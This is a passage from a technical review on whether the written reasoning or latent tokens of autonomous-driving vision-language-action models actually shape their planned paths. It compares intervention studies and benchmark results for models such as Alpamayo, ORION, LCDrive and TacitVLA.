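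The scoring is so lenient that it would not reveal a small change in the trajectory. In open-loop testing, a scene fails on distance only if the average or final error exceeds 8 metres, and on direction only if the heading error exceeds 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees. Extra braking of 0.2 metres per second squared moves the end of a three-second path by 0.9 metres, which would rarely change a score.

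The test can still rule out strong dependence on the text. A car that brakes from 12 metres per second to a stop in three seconds ends up 18 metres behind one that keeps its speed. A model that carried out many replaced decisions of this kind would score much lower. The text therefore can't have determined the manoeuvres of Song and colleagues' model in general, but it could have shifted the model's paths slightly.

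### How far the results can be reconciled

Song and colleagues tested a different model and used a coarser measure, so their result does not directly conflict with the others. The results for Alpamayo 1.5 are harder to reconcile, because Nguyen and colleagues found an effect, as did Manalu and colleagues, but Chembu and colleagues did not.

CARLA's simulated images may have increased the effect of the text on the trajectory, but results from real recordings suggest that they did not create it. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real driving, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the simulated images probably weaken its vision and give the text more influence, so they treat their effect sizes as upper bounds. Manalu and colleagues also found an effect on real recordings in Alpamayo's normal format. Expressed as extra braking, their largest average effect is about 0.1 metres per second squared, compared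 with 0.17 to 0.20 for the braking texts in CARLA. The comparison is rough because Manalu and colleagues include changes of steering and subtract the effect of a paraphrase.

Differences in the images are also a poor explanation for the lack of an effect in CausalDriveBench. Its scenes come from nuScenes, which was recorded with different cameras from those used for Alpamayo's training data. The four frames from each camera span 1.5 seconds, whereas Alpamayo 1.5 normally receives frames from the last 0.4 seconds. If unfamiliar input makes the model rely more on its text, Chembu and colleagues should have found a larger effect than Manalu and colleagues did.

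The paths stayed close together even though the edits were large, which makes the result more puzzling. Turning left and braking hard for a red light are bigger changes than most of those in the other studies, where an edit might change a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right.

The way Chembu and colleagues measured the paths explains more of the difference between the studies. Extra braking of 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second squared would move the end of a three-second path by 0.45 to 0.9 metres, which could easily look like no effect on a plot of a 30-metre path. So when the model still has the images and past motion, all three studies may have observed much the same thing, that the path moves a little but does not follow the new decision. Their results for removing the text also agree. In CausalDriveBench, Alpamayo 1.5's path looked the same without its reasoning, and in Manalu and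 colleagues' test, deleting the reasoning moved the path only 0.005 metres more than paraphrasing it did.

This doesn't explain why Alpamayo 1.5 did not respond to the new text when both the images and the past motion were hidden. The text should have had the most influence in that condition, as it did in OpenREAD. The new text may never have reached the action expert, the part of the model that plans the path. The action expert reads the KV cache, so if Chembu and colleagues did not recompute the cache for the new words, the expert would produce the same path for all five texts.

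Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the cache and checked their insertion with the unedited text. Manalu and colleagues also ran this check. In the appendix of *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu and colleagues do not state how they inserted the text, whether they recomputed the cache, or whether they checked the insertion with the unedited text. OpenREAD's response shows that their method could work for that model, but there is no similar check for Alpamayo.

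It is also unclear which part of Alpamayo produced the path. The benchmark's prompts instruct Alpamayo 1.5 to write its waypoints as structured text, but in NVIDIA's design the action expert produces them. If the rewriting test used those prompts, it measured how the language model writes coordinates, not how Alpamayo normally plans. The example prompts also state the car's current speed and navigation command, so the model might have had enough information to continue straight ahead even when the past motion was hidden.

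The appendix's claim that the reasoning and the trajectory come from parallel processes does not fit Alpamayo's published design, in which the expert plans with a cache that already includes the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues also showed directly that the reasoning text affects the trajectory in Alpamayo 1.5. When they put the original words back, the trajectory stayed exactly the same, and when they changed only those words, it moved in the direction the new words implied.

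On whether the text has any influence, the positive results therefore deserve more weight than the single scene in CausalDriveBench. They don't show that the influence is strong enough to determine the manoeuvre. To find out what happened in the remaining case, someone could repeat the green-light test with both inputs hidden, confirm that the original text reproduces the original path, and then measure in metres how far each of the five replacements moves the path.

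## What happens when the reasoning is squeezed into one planning token?

Alpamayo's planner can use separate vectors for each word of the reasoning, but ORION's written reasoning can affect the planned path only by changing a single vector, the planning token.

### How ORION gets from images to a path

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ORION*, describe a model that plans in four steps:

1. A module called the QT-Former condenses the camera images into 512 scene tokens. It also stores information from up to 16 earlier frames and retrieves whatever bears on the current scene, such as a traffic light that has changed.
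2. A language model with 7 billion parameters answers questions. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues tested, it describes the scene, lists the important objects and recommends an action. Each answer becomes part of the input for the next question.
3. A final planning prompt ends with a special token. The language model processes this token along with everything before it, and the vector it computes there is the planning token.
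4. A separate planner turns the vector into six candidate paths, one for each possible navigation command, and the current command selects one of them.

In *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (Babu, Coors and colleagues, 2026), the vector s consists of 4,096 numbers, and each path has six waypoints over three seconds. The planner converts s into a probability distribution over a hidden variable z, then decodes z into waypoints. Different random draws of z moved the path by less than a millimetre, so randomness in the planner can't explain the effects of rewriting the text.

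The training loss for the whole model is a sum:

L = L_qt + L_ce + L_vae + L_mse + L_col + L_bd.

L_qt scores how well the QT-Former detects objects and traffic lights and predicts the motion of other road users. L_ce scores the words of the answers. L_mse measures the distance from the recorded path, while L_col and L_bd penalise collisions and crossing the road boundary. The remaining term is

L_vae = D_KL(p(z | s), p(z | t)),

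where t is the recorded path. During training, a second small network converts t into its own distribution over z, and this loss grows with the difference between the two distributions.

Fu and colleagues train ORION in three stages. The first teaches it to answer questions, the second teaches it to plan without any question-and-answer pairs, and the third combines the two tasks. The model therefore learns to produce a usable planning token without writing out any reasoning first.

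ORION often skips the written reasoning when driving, too. Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman (2026), in *Orion-Lite*, observe that models of this kind typically run in a "direct" mode in closed-loop driving, going straight to the planning prompt to save time. Any explanation ORION gives afterwards comes too late to affect the path. Nguyen and colleagues instead had ORION write its answers before planning.

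### What the vector can lose, and what it can add

The planning token is large enough to hold the reasoning. If a language model chooses from 32,000 word pieces, each piece carries at most 15 bits of information, so answers totalling 200 pieces carry at most 3,000 bits. A planning token made of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 65,000 bits. A network couldn't use all of that capacity reliably, but the answers need less than 5% of it. Which information the token keeps depends mainly on what training rewards.

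Suppose the car stops for a pedestrian in one scene and for a red light in another, and the recorded path is the same in both. The losses on the path are just as low if the two planning tokens are identical as if they differ. At the next step, L_vae pushes the two scenes towards the same distribution over z, because their recorded paths are the same. The reason for stopping can therefore be lost between the written sentence and the path without increasing the loss.

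The stated manoeuvre can disappear as well. When ORION drives, it writes its answers a from its other inputs x, so the answers contain no new information about the path t that a good driver would take. The best prediction under a squared-error loss is the average path, and

E[t | x, a] = E[t | x].

A planning token computed from the images alone can score as well as one that uses the sentence. Writing the sentence might still help the model compute something its layers couldn't otherwise, but the path losses reward this only if the path improves. L_ce doesn't train the planning token to retain the reasoning either, because it scores the words of the answers, which come before the token and so don't depend on what its vector retains.

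Training may have been an exception. Fu and colleagues used another model, Qwen2-VL, to write the training answers, and gave it the car's future behaviour when it wrote the driving decisions. If those answers came before the planning token in training, they would have contained information about the recorded path that the images did not, and the path losses would have rewarded ORION for using it. ORION could therefore have learned to follow its text. Tests on the finished model suggest that it did not, perhaps because the second training stage had taught it to plan without answers.

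Compression can also fail in the opposite direction, when the vector contains information that the words leave out. The planning token has direct access to the scene tokens, so it can include the distance to a pedestrian whom the text never mentions. Babu and colleagues give an example with the navigation command, which does not appear in ORION's text prompt. After the first of the language model's 32 layers, a simple classifier could already identify the command from the vector in 97.7% of frames, compared with 16.7% by chance. (Neighbouring frames from one route could appear in both the training and the test data, so the true figure may be lower.)

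Babu and colleagues think the model infers the command from the scene. But Gu and colleagues list the driving command among the non-text inputs to ORION's language model, so the vector may copy it. Either way, the planner can receive information that is not available to someone reading the text.

In a masking test from the same study, Babu and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the planning token from the first layer's vectors. The resulting paths had an average error of 2.98 metres with all tokens available, 3.13 metres with only the vision tokens and 5.73 metres with only the text tokens. The vision tokens were therefore nearly enough for this reconstruction. The text was the same fixed prompt in every scene, so it could hardly have helped, and the test does not show that ORION ignores reasoning when it writes some.

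*Orion-Lite* offers better evidence that the planner doesn't need the written reasoning. Gu and colleagues replaced ORION's language model with a network about a seventieth of its size that receives no text. They trained it both to copy ORION's planning token and to match recorded paths. They tested it on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where the driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. It scored 80.6, compared with 77.7 for ORION.

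Copying the vector still helped the small network, which scored only 73.9 when trained on recorded paths alone. ORION's planning token contains something useful for driving that the recorded paths don't teach, and question-and-answer training may have contributed to it. Fu and colleagues report that ORION itself scored 74.10 without most of that training and 77.74 with it. The higher scores show a benefit to driving, but they aren't evidence of faithfulness.

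### Rewriting ORION's answers

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of the words by replacing all three of ORION's answers before the planning prompt. They first took text that ORION had written when the car braked and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty urban road. This shortened the three-second path in 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it in 81.4% of steps, by 0.429 metres on average. Replacing each answer with the word "depicts", repeated to the same length, shortened the path in 90.4% of steps, by 0.846 metres on average.

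The original text came from a braking step, but it describes a clear road and recommends keeping speed, so it doesn't really explain the braking. It also mentions a stationary car 30 metres ahead, which might justify slowing a little. But when Nguyen and colleagues changed the object list and the recommendation, the effect stayed the same at many steps. Changing the generic description of buildings and weather did alter the effect.

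The next table gives their results over more runs. The path columns show the average change in the three-second path, in metres, and the last column shows the car's average speed on the urban road when it followed the altered plans.

| Inserted text | What the text calls for | Path, urban road | Path, suburban road | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION's own | – | 0.000 | 0.000 | 6.45 |
| Text from a braking step | Keep speed | −0.426 | −0.310 | 5.43 |
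| The same words, shuffled | – | −0.417 | −0.240 | 5.41 |
| Distant car, no threat | Keep speed | +0.217 | +0.089 | 8.13 |
| Pedestrian in the lane | Stop | +0.187 | +0.090 | 8.17 |
| Red light | Stop | +0.220 | +0.130 | 8.18 |
| Clear road | Accelerate | +0.172 | +0.124 | 6.35 |
| "Depicts", 3 times per answer | – | +0.232 | +0.255 | 8.18 |
| "Depicts", 150 times per answer | – | −3.716 | −5.318 | 3.53 |

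The most worrying result came from the pedestrian text. Despite the instruction to stop, the car's average speed in closed-loop driving rose from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second, close to the simulation's maximum of 8.5. The acceleration text lengthened single plans, but in closed loop the car braked slightly more often, on 23.3 steps per run compared with 20.3 for ORION's own text. That difference comes from only three runs and is too small to mean much by itself.

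The coherent texts are more informative than the repeated word, because a model that reacts strongly to a nonsense string could also react to meaning. Orders to stop and to accelerate changed single plans by about the same amount in the same direction. Two texts of about the same length that both called for keeping speed changed them in opposite directions. Length also matters for the repeated word, but it can't explain why the two keep-speed texts had opposite effects.

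Manalu and colleagues reached a similar result on 799 scenes of real driving. Deleting ORION's reasoning moved the path 0.178 metres more than paraphrasing it did, and replacing it with dots moved the path 0.194 metres more. Reversing the decision had no additional effect (−0.018 metres), and a decision borrowed from another scene added only 0.022 metres. A stiffly worded template that contradicted the decision added 0.107 metres. Blanking the cameras moved the path by 2.41 metres.

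To change the decision, they edited only the justification that follows ORION's recommended action, so the original recommendation may still have been in the text. This weakens their result, but not that of Nguyen and colleagues, who replaced every answer. Together, the two studies are good evidence that ORION's planning token responds to the text but not to its meaning. This supports the idea that ORION's alignment score is high because the images shape both its reasoning and its trajectory.

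But both groups tested the same model, so the result can't be generalized to every planning token. A vector of this size could preserve a decision if the model were trained to encode it there.

### Other planners that read hidden states

ORION is one of several designs in which a planner uses a language model's hidden states, the vectors inside the network, instead of its words. *ReCogDrive* (2025) first trains a language model on 3.1 million driving questions and answers, then freezes it while a diffusion planner learns to turn its hidden states into paths. Because the language model is frozen, training on path errors can't erase a sentence's meaning from the hidden states, as it could in ORION. But the planner can still learn to ignore whatever doesn't help it predict the path.

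*SGDrive* (2026) gives its planner vectors that represent the scene and its likely future, to avoid "intermediate, lossy representations". This keeps detail that written reasoning loses, but it also gives the planner more information that a reviewer cannot read.

In *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (2026), the language model writes about the scene, events, risks and its decision. The planner receives three hidden-state vectors from it, one each for speed, steering and the overall plan. Separating them might make the signal easier to study, but it does not guarantee that the "speed" vector contains the speed decision in the text. The planner also receives a map-like view of the scene, features of nearby road users and the car's own motion. Even if the three vectors matched the text, the planned path could depend on these other inputs instead.

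ORION is easier to test in one respect, because its language model passes everything to the planner through one vector. Researchers can record that vector before and after an edit and know they haven't missed another connection between the language model and the planner. With the planner in *Beyond Retrieval Relevance*, they would also have to test what it does when the hidden states it receives conflict with its other inputs.

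### A short command in place of a vector

A different kind of bottleneck is a short command that people can read, such as "slow down, keep lane". Foutter and colleagues' vocabulary has 96 label pairs, so each command carries less than 7 bits, too little to hide a pedestrian's distance. But the planner usually also receives the images, so it can still use information that the command leaves out.

In Fu and colleagues' own comparison, commands look like a poor choice. They kept the sensors and language model the same and changed only the output. Writing the path as plain text scored 42.23 on Bench2Drive. Passing a command to VAD, an older planner, scored only slightly higher, while ORION's vector and planner scored 77.74. They acknowledge that VAD may have limited the command's score, since it scores about the same without a language model.

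A later model, *MindDrive* (2025), supports that explanation. One version of a language model chooses a command, and another version turns the command into a path. Gu and colleagues list MindDrive's driving score as 78.0, about the same as ORION's, so a readable command need not make a model drive worse. The second version also receives the scene and the navigation instruction, so the command doesn't determine the path alone, and the final path again comes from hidden states.

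*Senna-2* (2026) tests whether a command controls the planner. On an empty road, the experiment fixed the decision at "accelerate", "keep" or "decelerate" for the whole drive, and the car's speed clearly followed each one. ORION fails the same kind of test when the intervention changes a full explanation instead of a command. The original Senna also sent commands to a separate planner, but the car's speed differed much less clearly between the three commands. So a readable command doesn't guarantee control, and the planner has to learn to follow it. *Senna-2* also reports a 19.3% improvement in a score for how well decisions and plans agree, but the fixed commands are better evidence of control because a decision and a plan can agree when something else causes both.

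An empty road is an easy test because nothing in the images contradicts the command. Sending "accelerate" with a stopped car ahead would be more informative, but a good planner should not accelerate there, so researchers would have to decide in advance which commands the planner may override.

If "decelerate" reliably slows the car, the command explains why the planned path is short, but it doesn't establish that the model chose "decelerate" because of the pedestrian in its written reasoning. To test that, researchers would have to rewrite the reasoning, let the model choose a command again, and see whether the choice changes. A readable command lets them test the link from reasoning to command separately from the link from command to path. With a planning token, they can measure how far the vector moves after an edit, but they can't read from it whether the decision changed from "yield"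 to "proceed".

### When the signal is out of date

Some systems run a slow language model beside a fast planner. Fu and colleagues describe two of them, DriveVLM and Senna. DriveVLM's language model produces rough paths at a low rate, and a faster network refines them. Senna's language model sends commands instead. The planner has to produce new paths before the language model's next output is ready, so it reuses the previous output.

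Suppose the slow model takes L seconds and starts again as soon as it finishes. Each signal is already L seconds old when it arrives, and the planner uses it for another L seconds, so its age ranges from

L to 2L.

Gu and colleagues list average times of 0.8 seconds per step for ORION and 4.1 seconds for SimLingo. If a slow reasoner took as long as SimLingo, a car travelling at 12 metres per second would cover 49 to 98 metres between capturing the image behind a signal and using that signal. If the system runs its reasoner only when a scene looks difficult, the signal's age has no fixed upper limit.

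The delay can make a correct explanation look wrong. The slow model might write that the road is clear two seconds before a pedestrian steps out. If the fast planner then brakes because of the new images, the log will show a braking path beside a sentence about a clear road. The sentence was true of the earlier image, but it doesn't explain the braking.

The reverse case is harder to judge. If a pedestrian has left the road but the old "yield" signal still slows the car, the text correctly explains why the car is slow but no longer describes the scene. A reviewer who compares the text only with the current images would call it a hallucination. Reviewers can tell these cases apart only if the log records when the slow model's image was taken and when the planner used the signal.

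Commands probably stay correct longer than vectors. "Yield" can remain correct while the car approaches a crossing, because the fast planner gets the current distance from new images. A vector might contain the old distance, which becomes less accurate as the car moves. A simple rule can also cancel an outdated command, for example by dropping "proceed" when the cameras detect someone in the lane. To write such a rule for a planning token, engineers would first have to work out what its numbers mean.

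Researchers could measure the problem by replaying a drive with the signal delayed by one more cycle and everything else unchanged. If the path stays the same in scenes where the decision should have changed, the planner probably isn't using the signal much. If the car brakes late or keeps yielding to an empty crossing, the signal affects the path, and its age is a safety problem.

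## What changes when latent tokens replace the written reasoning?

A driving model can avoid acting on outdated reasoning by not writing it out. Several recent models, including OneVL, compute latent tokens, which are vectors, in place of words. A planner might rely on these tokens more than it relied on text, but a reviewer can't read them.

The idea of reasoning in latent tokens comes from language models. Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut in 2024. *GeoVLDrive* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as passing hidden states from one step to the next. An ordinary chain of thought passes on a word at each step.

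### Why developers drop the words

A language model needs another pass through its network for each token it writes, so written reasoning slows planning. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) timed an NVIDIA driving model with 3.9 billion parameters, which took 269 milliseconds per plan with written reasoning and 127 without. The text accounted for 142 milliseconds, or 53% of the total, in which a car travelling at 12 metres per second would cover 1.7 metres.

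Other models are much slower. Tang and colleagues list 6.58 seconds per plan for a model that writes its reasoning and 4.46 seconds for OneVL. A car travelling at 12 metres per second would still cover about 54 metres before OneVL's plan was ready. OneVL also scored slightly higher on NAVSIM than the model that writes its reasoning, 88.84 compared with 88.29.

Developers can also save time while keeping the written reasoning. Dinh (2026), in *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, made Alpamayo's reasoning step about four times faster by having a component that uses less compute handle the predictable words. With the same speed-up, the text in Lu and colleagues' model would add about 36 milliseconds instead of 142. Dinh also observes that most of Alpamayo's reasoning follows from the car's recent motion, and only a small fraction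 of the tokens need new visual evidence.

The other reason to replace written reasoning with latent tokens is that language describes geometry poorly. Tang and colleagues point out that "trash bin" and "stalled car" are far apart in meaning, although a driver has to avoid both in much the same way. A sentence like "A car is cutting in from the right" also leaves out the size of the gap and how fast it is closing. Adding those numbers would make the text longer and slower to generate.

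### LCDrive's candidate paths and predicted traffic

Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced LCDrive, a half-billion-parameter model that reasons by trying out possible paths:

1. The model predicts two vectors that summarise where nearby road users have been over the past second.
2. It proposes one second of driving as ten action tokens, using the same vocabulary of 1,024 small movements as the final path.
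3. It predicts two more vectors, which represent where the other road users would be, relative to the car, if the car made that move.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has a five-second candidate path, then generates a second candidate in the same way.
5. It produces the final 6.4-second path as 64 action tokens, which can attend to both candidates and all the predictions, as well as to the images and the car's past motion.

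Tan and colleagues trained LCDrive to propose paths by having it reproduce two per scene, sampled from a frozen model that does not reason. For the predictions, they recalculated the recorded positions of other road users relative to where each proposed path would put the car, and an encoder turned the results into target vectors. The other road users never react in these targets, so if a proposal cuts in front of a van, the van still follows its recorded path. LCDrive therefore learns about relative positions from the targets, but not about how its driving would affect other people.

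In the RL stage, the reward depends only on how close the final path is to the human driver's, but training on this reward also changes the probability of the proposals that precede the path. The table compares the resulting model with the alternatives.

| Reasoning before the path | ADE (m) | Off the road within 5 s (%) | Collision within 5 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.762 | 5.279 | 2.207 |
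| Text | 1.650 | 3.005 | 0.905 |
| Latent, before RL | 1.668 | 3.536 | 1.591 |
| Latent, after RL | 1.626 | 3.292 | 0.836 |

Latent reasoning clearly beats no reasoning, but its advantage over text reasoning is less certain. The Alpamayo-R1 team had trained the text model on over 100 times as much driving data as the latent model. But Tan and colleagues gave only the latent model the additional RL stage, and before that stage the text model was slightly more accurate.

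The LCDrive paper says that LCDrive has a lower error than the text model in every type of scene, but in its results the text model has the lower error in 9 of 15. These include cut-ins (1.884 metres for the text model and 2.385 for LCDrive) and scenes with pedestrians and cyclists (1.655 and 1.707). Averaged over the 14 specific types of scene, both models have an error of about 1.78 metres. LCDrive's overall advantage comes from the remaining category, "general driving", which makes up 30% of the clips. This pattern is disappointing because predicting other road users should help most in interactive scenes such as cut-ins.

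The claim of faster inference is also doubtful. LCDrive generates about 120 reasoning tokens by default, while the text model averages 72. Shorter versions use as few as 24, but Tan and colleagues tested those only when the model was given the true positions of other road users. They report no running times.

### Does LCDrive use its candidates?

Tan and colleagues argue that the proposals shape the final path, because it lies close to one of them. But in the version with RL and true positions supplied, the final path was on average 0.581 metres from the nearer proposal, while the two proposals were only 0.353 metres from each other. Any similarity could also arise because the same images and past motion shaped all three paths.

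Supplying the true future positions of other road users gives somewhat better evidence. Before RL, a model that received only their true recent positions had an error of 1.393 metres, compared with 1.268 metres for one that also received their true future positions during its reasoning. The planner can therefore use information from the prediction vectors. But the true future positions contain information that the cameras don't capture, whereas LCDrive makes its own predictions from inputs the planner already receives, so the planner may gain much less from using them.

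A reviewer can plot LCDrive's proposals because they use the same action tokens as the final path. This is an advantage over most latent reasoning, since the plots show which paths the model generated before the final one. The proposals' average error from the human path barely changed during RL (0.976 metres before and 0.961 after), so they still look like sensible driving rather than the arbitrary code that RL could have produced.

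The predictions about traffic are harder to inspect because LCDrive has no decoder for the vectors that encode them. The paper's pictures of traffic come from the version that receives the true positions, so they show the recorded future rather than the model's own predictions. LCDrive also writes no text, so a reviewer might see that it evaluated braking but not which road user it was braking for.

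### LaST-VLA's geometry and motion latents

The model in *LaST-VLA* (Luo et al.) processes an image from the front camera, generates 36 latent tokens for motion and 12 for geometry, and then writes the path as coordinates. The latent tokens do not correspond to candidate paths.

During training, small networks called adapters convert the motion latents into features that should match those of Cosmos, a video prediction model. Other adapters convert the geometry latents into features that should match those of VGGT, a model that recovers three-dimensional structure from images. The adapters also receive features from the camera image, so they could learn to match the targets without using the latents. Luo and colleagues randomly hide part of the image features to make it harder to ignore the latents.

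In the first training stage, a mask keeps the path tokens from attending to the image. Unless the mask also blocks the route through the prompt, some visual information could still bypass the latents, because the prompt tokens come after the image and can carry information from it.

Very little of the training in planning happens under this restriction. In the first stage, the path error has a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for matching the geometry and motion features. The second stage reverses these weights and removes the mask. The first stage takes about one hour, the second three and a half, and RL another 48. LaST-VLA therefore learns to plan mostly while it can use the image directly, though the early restriction may still make it more likely to use the latents.

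They report these NAVSIM scores after RL:

| Reasoning | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 86.0 |
| Text | 87.2 |
| Latent, without geometry and motion targets | 89.8 |
| Latent, with geometry and motion targets | 91.3 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that leaving the latents unsupervised degrades planning, which is true only in comparison with supervised latents. Without the supervision targets, the score fluctuated during RL and ended 1.5 points lower, but it was still 2.6 points higher than with text. Almost two-thirds of the gain over text therefore came without training the latents to encode geometry or motion. The extra computation at the latent positions may matter more than what they were meant to encode.

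The other ablations also compare separately trained models, so they don't establish what the planner uses either. Removing the motion latents lowered the score by 0.3 points and removing the geometry latents lowered it by 0.4, so the model scores nearly as well with either group alone. Training without the special mask lowered the score by 0.9 points.

LaST-VLA gives a reviewer less to inspect than LCDrive does. It provides no text or candidate paths, and its adapters produce features for comparison with those of other networks. Even a close match would be hard to interpret, because the adapters' output combines the latents with the image.

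### Latents with readable outputs beside them

Two models from November 2026 attach readable predictions to their latents. GeoVLDrive, from Huang and colleagues, has separate groups of latents for the future shape of the scene, the motion of one important road user, and the car's manoeuvre. Small output networks convert these latents into depth maps for up to two seconds ahead, a four-second path for that road user, and labels for speed and steering.

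The three groups of latents follow a fixed order of scene, motion and manoeuvre. Each group can attend to the groups before it, but information can't flow directly in the other direction. The planner reads all of them, along with features taken directly from the scene. As in ReCogDrive, errors in the path don't change the language model, so training the planner can't erase the meaning of the latents.

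GeoVLDrive is trained on written reasoning but doesn't need to generate any when it plans. Adding the three groups of latent tokens raised the NAVSIM score from 90.1 to 91.0. A reviewer can check whether the model identified the right pedestrian and chose "yield", which makes these outputs much more useful than an unlabelled vector. But the planner takes the vectors behind those outputs as input, and may use other information in them.

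Xiaomi's car division, Xiaomi EV, describes a larger system in *DriveFoundry* (2026). Its model, Xiaomi-Drive-o1, can run up to five blocks that pass latents to one another: perception, causation, action, world and value. The causation block identifies what matters for the decision, the world block predicts how the scene would look after a candidate path, and the value block rates the candidates. In routine scenes the model can skip all but the action and value blocks.

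This design allows a better test than comparing separately trained models, because Xiaomi EV can run or skip the additional blocks without changing the weights. The model was also trained with different combinations of blocks, so it has already run with some of them skipped. The results below are for the version with 0.8 billion parameters.

| Training | Additional blocks run | Error of the closest of six paths over 5 s (m) | Close encounters (%) | Left the road (%) |
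|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action and value only | None | 1.93 | 43.6 | 23.9 |
| All tasks | None | 0.89 | 30.8 | 19.7 |
| All tasks | All | 0.83 | 23.5 | 12.5 |
| All tasks | Chosen for each scene | 0.80 | 23.7 | 12.7 |

Training on all the tasks cut the rate of close encounters by 12.8 percentage points, even with the additional blocks switched off. Running the blocks cut it by another 7.3 points, or about 117 of the 1,607 simulated scenes, so the latents almost certainly affect the driving. But as with SimLingo's language, switching the blocks off removes both their content and their computation, so the test doesn't show that a latent about a pedestrian makes the car yield.

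Xiaomi-Drive-o1 also produces readable explanations. In a blind comparison on 298 difficult scenes, human judges checked explanations for correct facts, decisions and causes, and accepted 84.2% of Xiaomi-Drive-o1's, compared with 78.5% of Alpamayo 2 Super's. But Xiaomi-Drive-o1's action block reads the latents, not the explanation, so editing the explanation would not change the path. If the model skips the causation block, it also produces no new causal analysis for that moment.

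Xiaomi EV tested the system in real cars, where it ran ten times per second on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. The approach looks practical, although a system tested on such hardware is still some way from use in production cars. The company also kept a readable explanation in the car, so the system can plan without written reasoning and still display an explanation.

### When the reasoning only shapes training

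Developers can also use reasoning to train a model that then plans without first generating text or latent tokens. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes one example, VERDI, as distilling the reasoning of a vision-language model into a modular driving system. Distillation trains one model to reproduce something that another has learned, so the driving system can learn useful patterns without repeating the reasoning in every scene. A reviewer could still inspect the modules' outputs, such as detected objects or predicted motion, but any sentence shown beside them would not be the reasoning used in training, whose effect is already in the system's weights.

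Lu and colleagues provide the most direct test of this approach. They trained three versions of the same model on the same driving data:

- The first learned to plan without any written reasoning.
- The second learned to write reasoning, and its action expert could read that text.
- The third, TacitVLA, learned to write the same reasoning, but a mask prevented its action expert from reading it.

TacitVLA doesn't generate the text at run time, because the planner can't use it. Lu and colleagues tested all three in 441 simulated scenes.

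| Version | Overall score (%) | At-fault collisions (%) | Left the road (%) | Time per plan (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 46.4 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 127 |
| Planner reads the text | 52.3 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 269 |
| TacitVLA | 52.5 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 127 |

TacitVLA got the whole improvement in the overall score without giving its planner any written reasoning, so learning to write the reasoning must have improved the representations that the planner uses. This is the functional benefit that Foutter and colleagues distinguish from faithfulness, and it could also explain why Alpamayo-R1 drives better after training on reasoning.

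The collision results are less clear. TacitVLA caused about as many collisions as the model without reasoning, while the version that reads its text caused fewer. The difference between 6.7% and 5.5% is about five scenes, so it may be chance. Still, the test is worth repeating with more dangerous scenes before concluding that reading the text has no safety benefit.

Lu and colleagues also point out that the model writes its reasoning from the same inputs the planner already receives. Reading the text therefore gives the planner extra computation, but no new information about the scene. The result might be different if the text recorded something that was no longer visible. In one of their robot tasks, which requires pressing a button a certain number of times, the model without reasoning succeeded in 7.7% of trials, while TacitVLA succeeded in 74.3% because it could read its written record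 of earlier steps. A driving model might similarly benefit from a note about a cyclist who has disappeared behind a van, but the driving version discards its text after each plan.

Lu and colleagues suggest that TacitVLA could still write an explanation for interpretability while the car carries out the plan, but they leave this to future work. A reviewer would know from this design that the explanation had no effect on the current path, even if the two matched closely.

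### More influence, less to read

Tang and colleagues write that text is easy to inspect but may have little connection to the planned path, while latent tokens can affect planning directly but are difficult to interpret. Their survey doesn't claim that latent tokens influence the path more than text does, and the individual studies support that idea unevenly.

| Model | What a reviewer can inspect | Role of written reasoning | Evidence that the latents or text affect the path |
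|---|---|---|---|
| LCDrive | Two candidate paths, but not the predicted traffic | Absent | Supplying true future positions improves accuracy |
| LaST-VLA | Features for comparison with other networks | Absent | Separately trained models score higher with latents |
| GeoVLDrive | Depth maps, one road user's predicted path and the manoeuvre | Used in training only | Separately trained models score higher with latents |
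| Xiaomi-Drive-o1 | Objects, causes, decisions, predicted scenes and an explanation | Side output | Running the additional blocks changes how the same model drives |
| TacitVLA | The path, and possibly an explanation written afterwards | Used in training, and possibly a side output | The mask rules out any effect of the current text |

Xiaomi-Drive-o1 has the best evidence that latent tokens affect the path, but its experiment only switches blocks on and off. Manalu and colleagues changed the meaning of written decisions and checked whether the path changed to match, but none of these studies does the same with latent tokens.

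LCDrive would be the easiest model to test this way. Researchers could replace both proposed paths with ones that change lanes, recompute the predicted traffic, and keep the images and past motion fixed. If the final path moved towards the new lane, the proposals would have helped cause it. If it didn't move, they would explain it no better than text that has no effect on the plan.

The same test is harder with vectors that can't be translated exactly into words. In GeoVLDrive, for example, researchers could copy the manoeuvre latents from a scene labelled "yield" into one labelled "proceed". If the car then slowed down, it might be because the vectors contain the decision to yield, or because they also contain the distance to a pedestrian in the original scene. Tang and colleagues recommend that an intervention leave the intermediate state valid, but here the researchers would also need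 to know what they had changed besides the decision.

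## Can latent reasoning be turned back into words a reviewer can trust?

Researchers need a way to read a latent before they can tell whether it contains a decision to yield. Developers can give latents a meaning in advance, or train a decoder to describe them in words or images. Researchers can also search the vectors of a finished model for directions that represent something, such as a pedestrian ahead. Any of these methods can produce an accurate description of the road that leaves out the information the planner used.

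### Drawing latents on a map

LCDrive's proposed paths are the easiest latents to read. To draw one, a reviewer looks up the small movement each of its 50 tokens stands for and adds the movements in order. No second network has to interpret the tokens, so the drawing must match the proposed path.

Drawings of a model's latent reasoning can still mislead if they are selective. LCDrive generates two proposals per scene, but Tan and colleagues illustrate only the one closest to the final path. This makes the model appear to have followed its plan, so a reviewer would need to see both proposals.

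LCDrive's predictions about traffic also have a defined meaning, but they are much harder to draw. Each prediction compresses up to 64 nearby road users into two vectors. The encoder came from a network trained to predict trajectories, and that training didn't require the road users' positions to be recoverable from the vectors. Two arrangements of traffic that require the same driving might therefore produce almost the same vectors.

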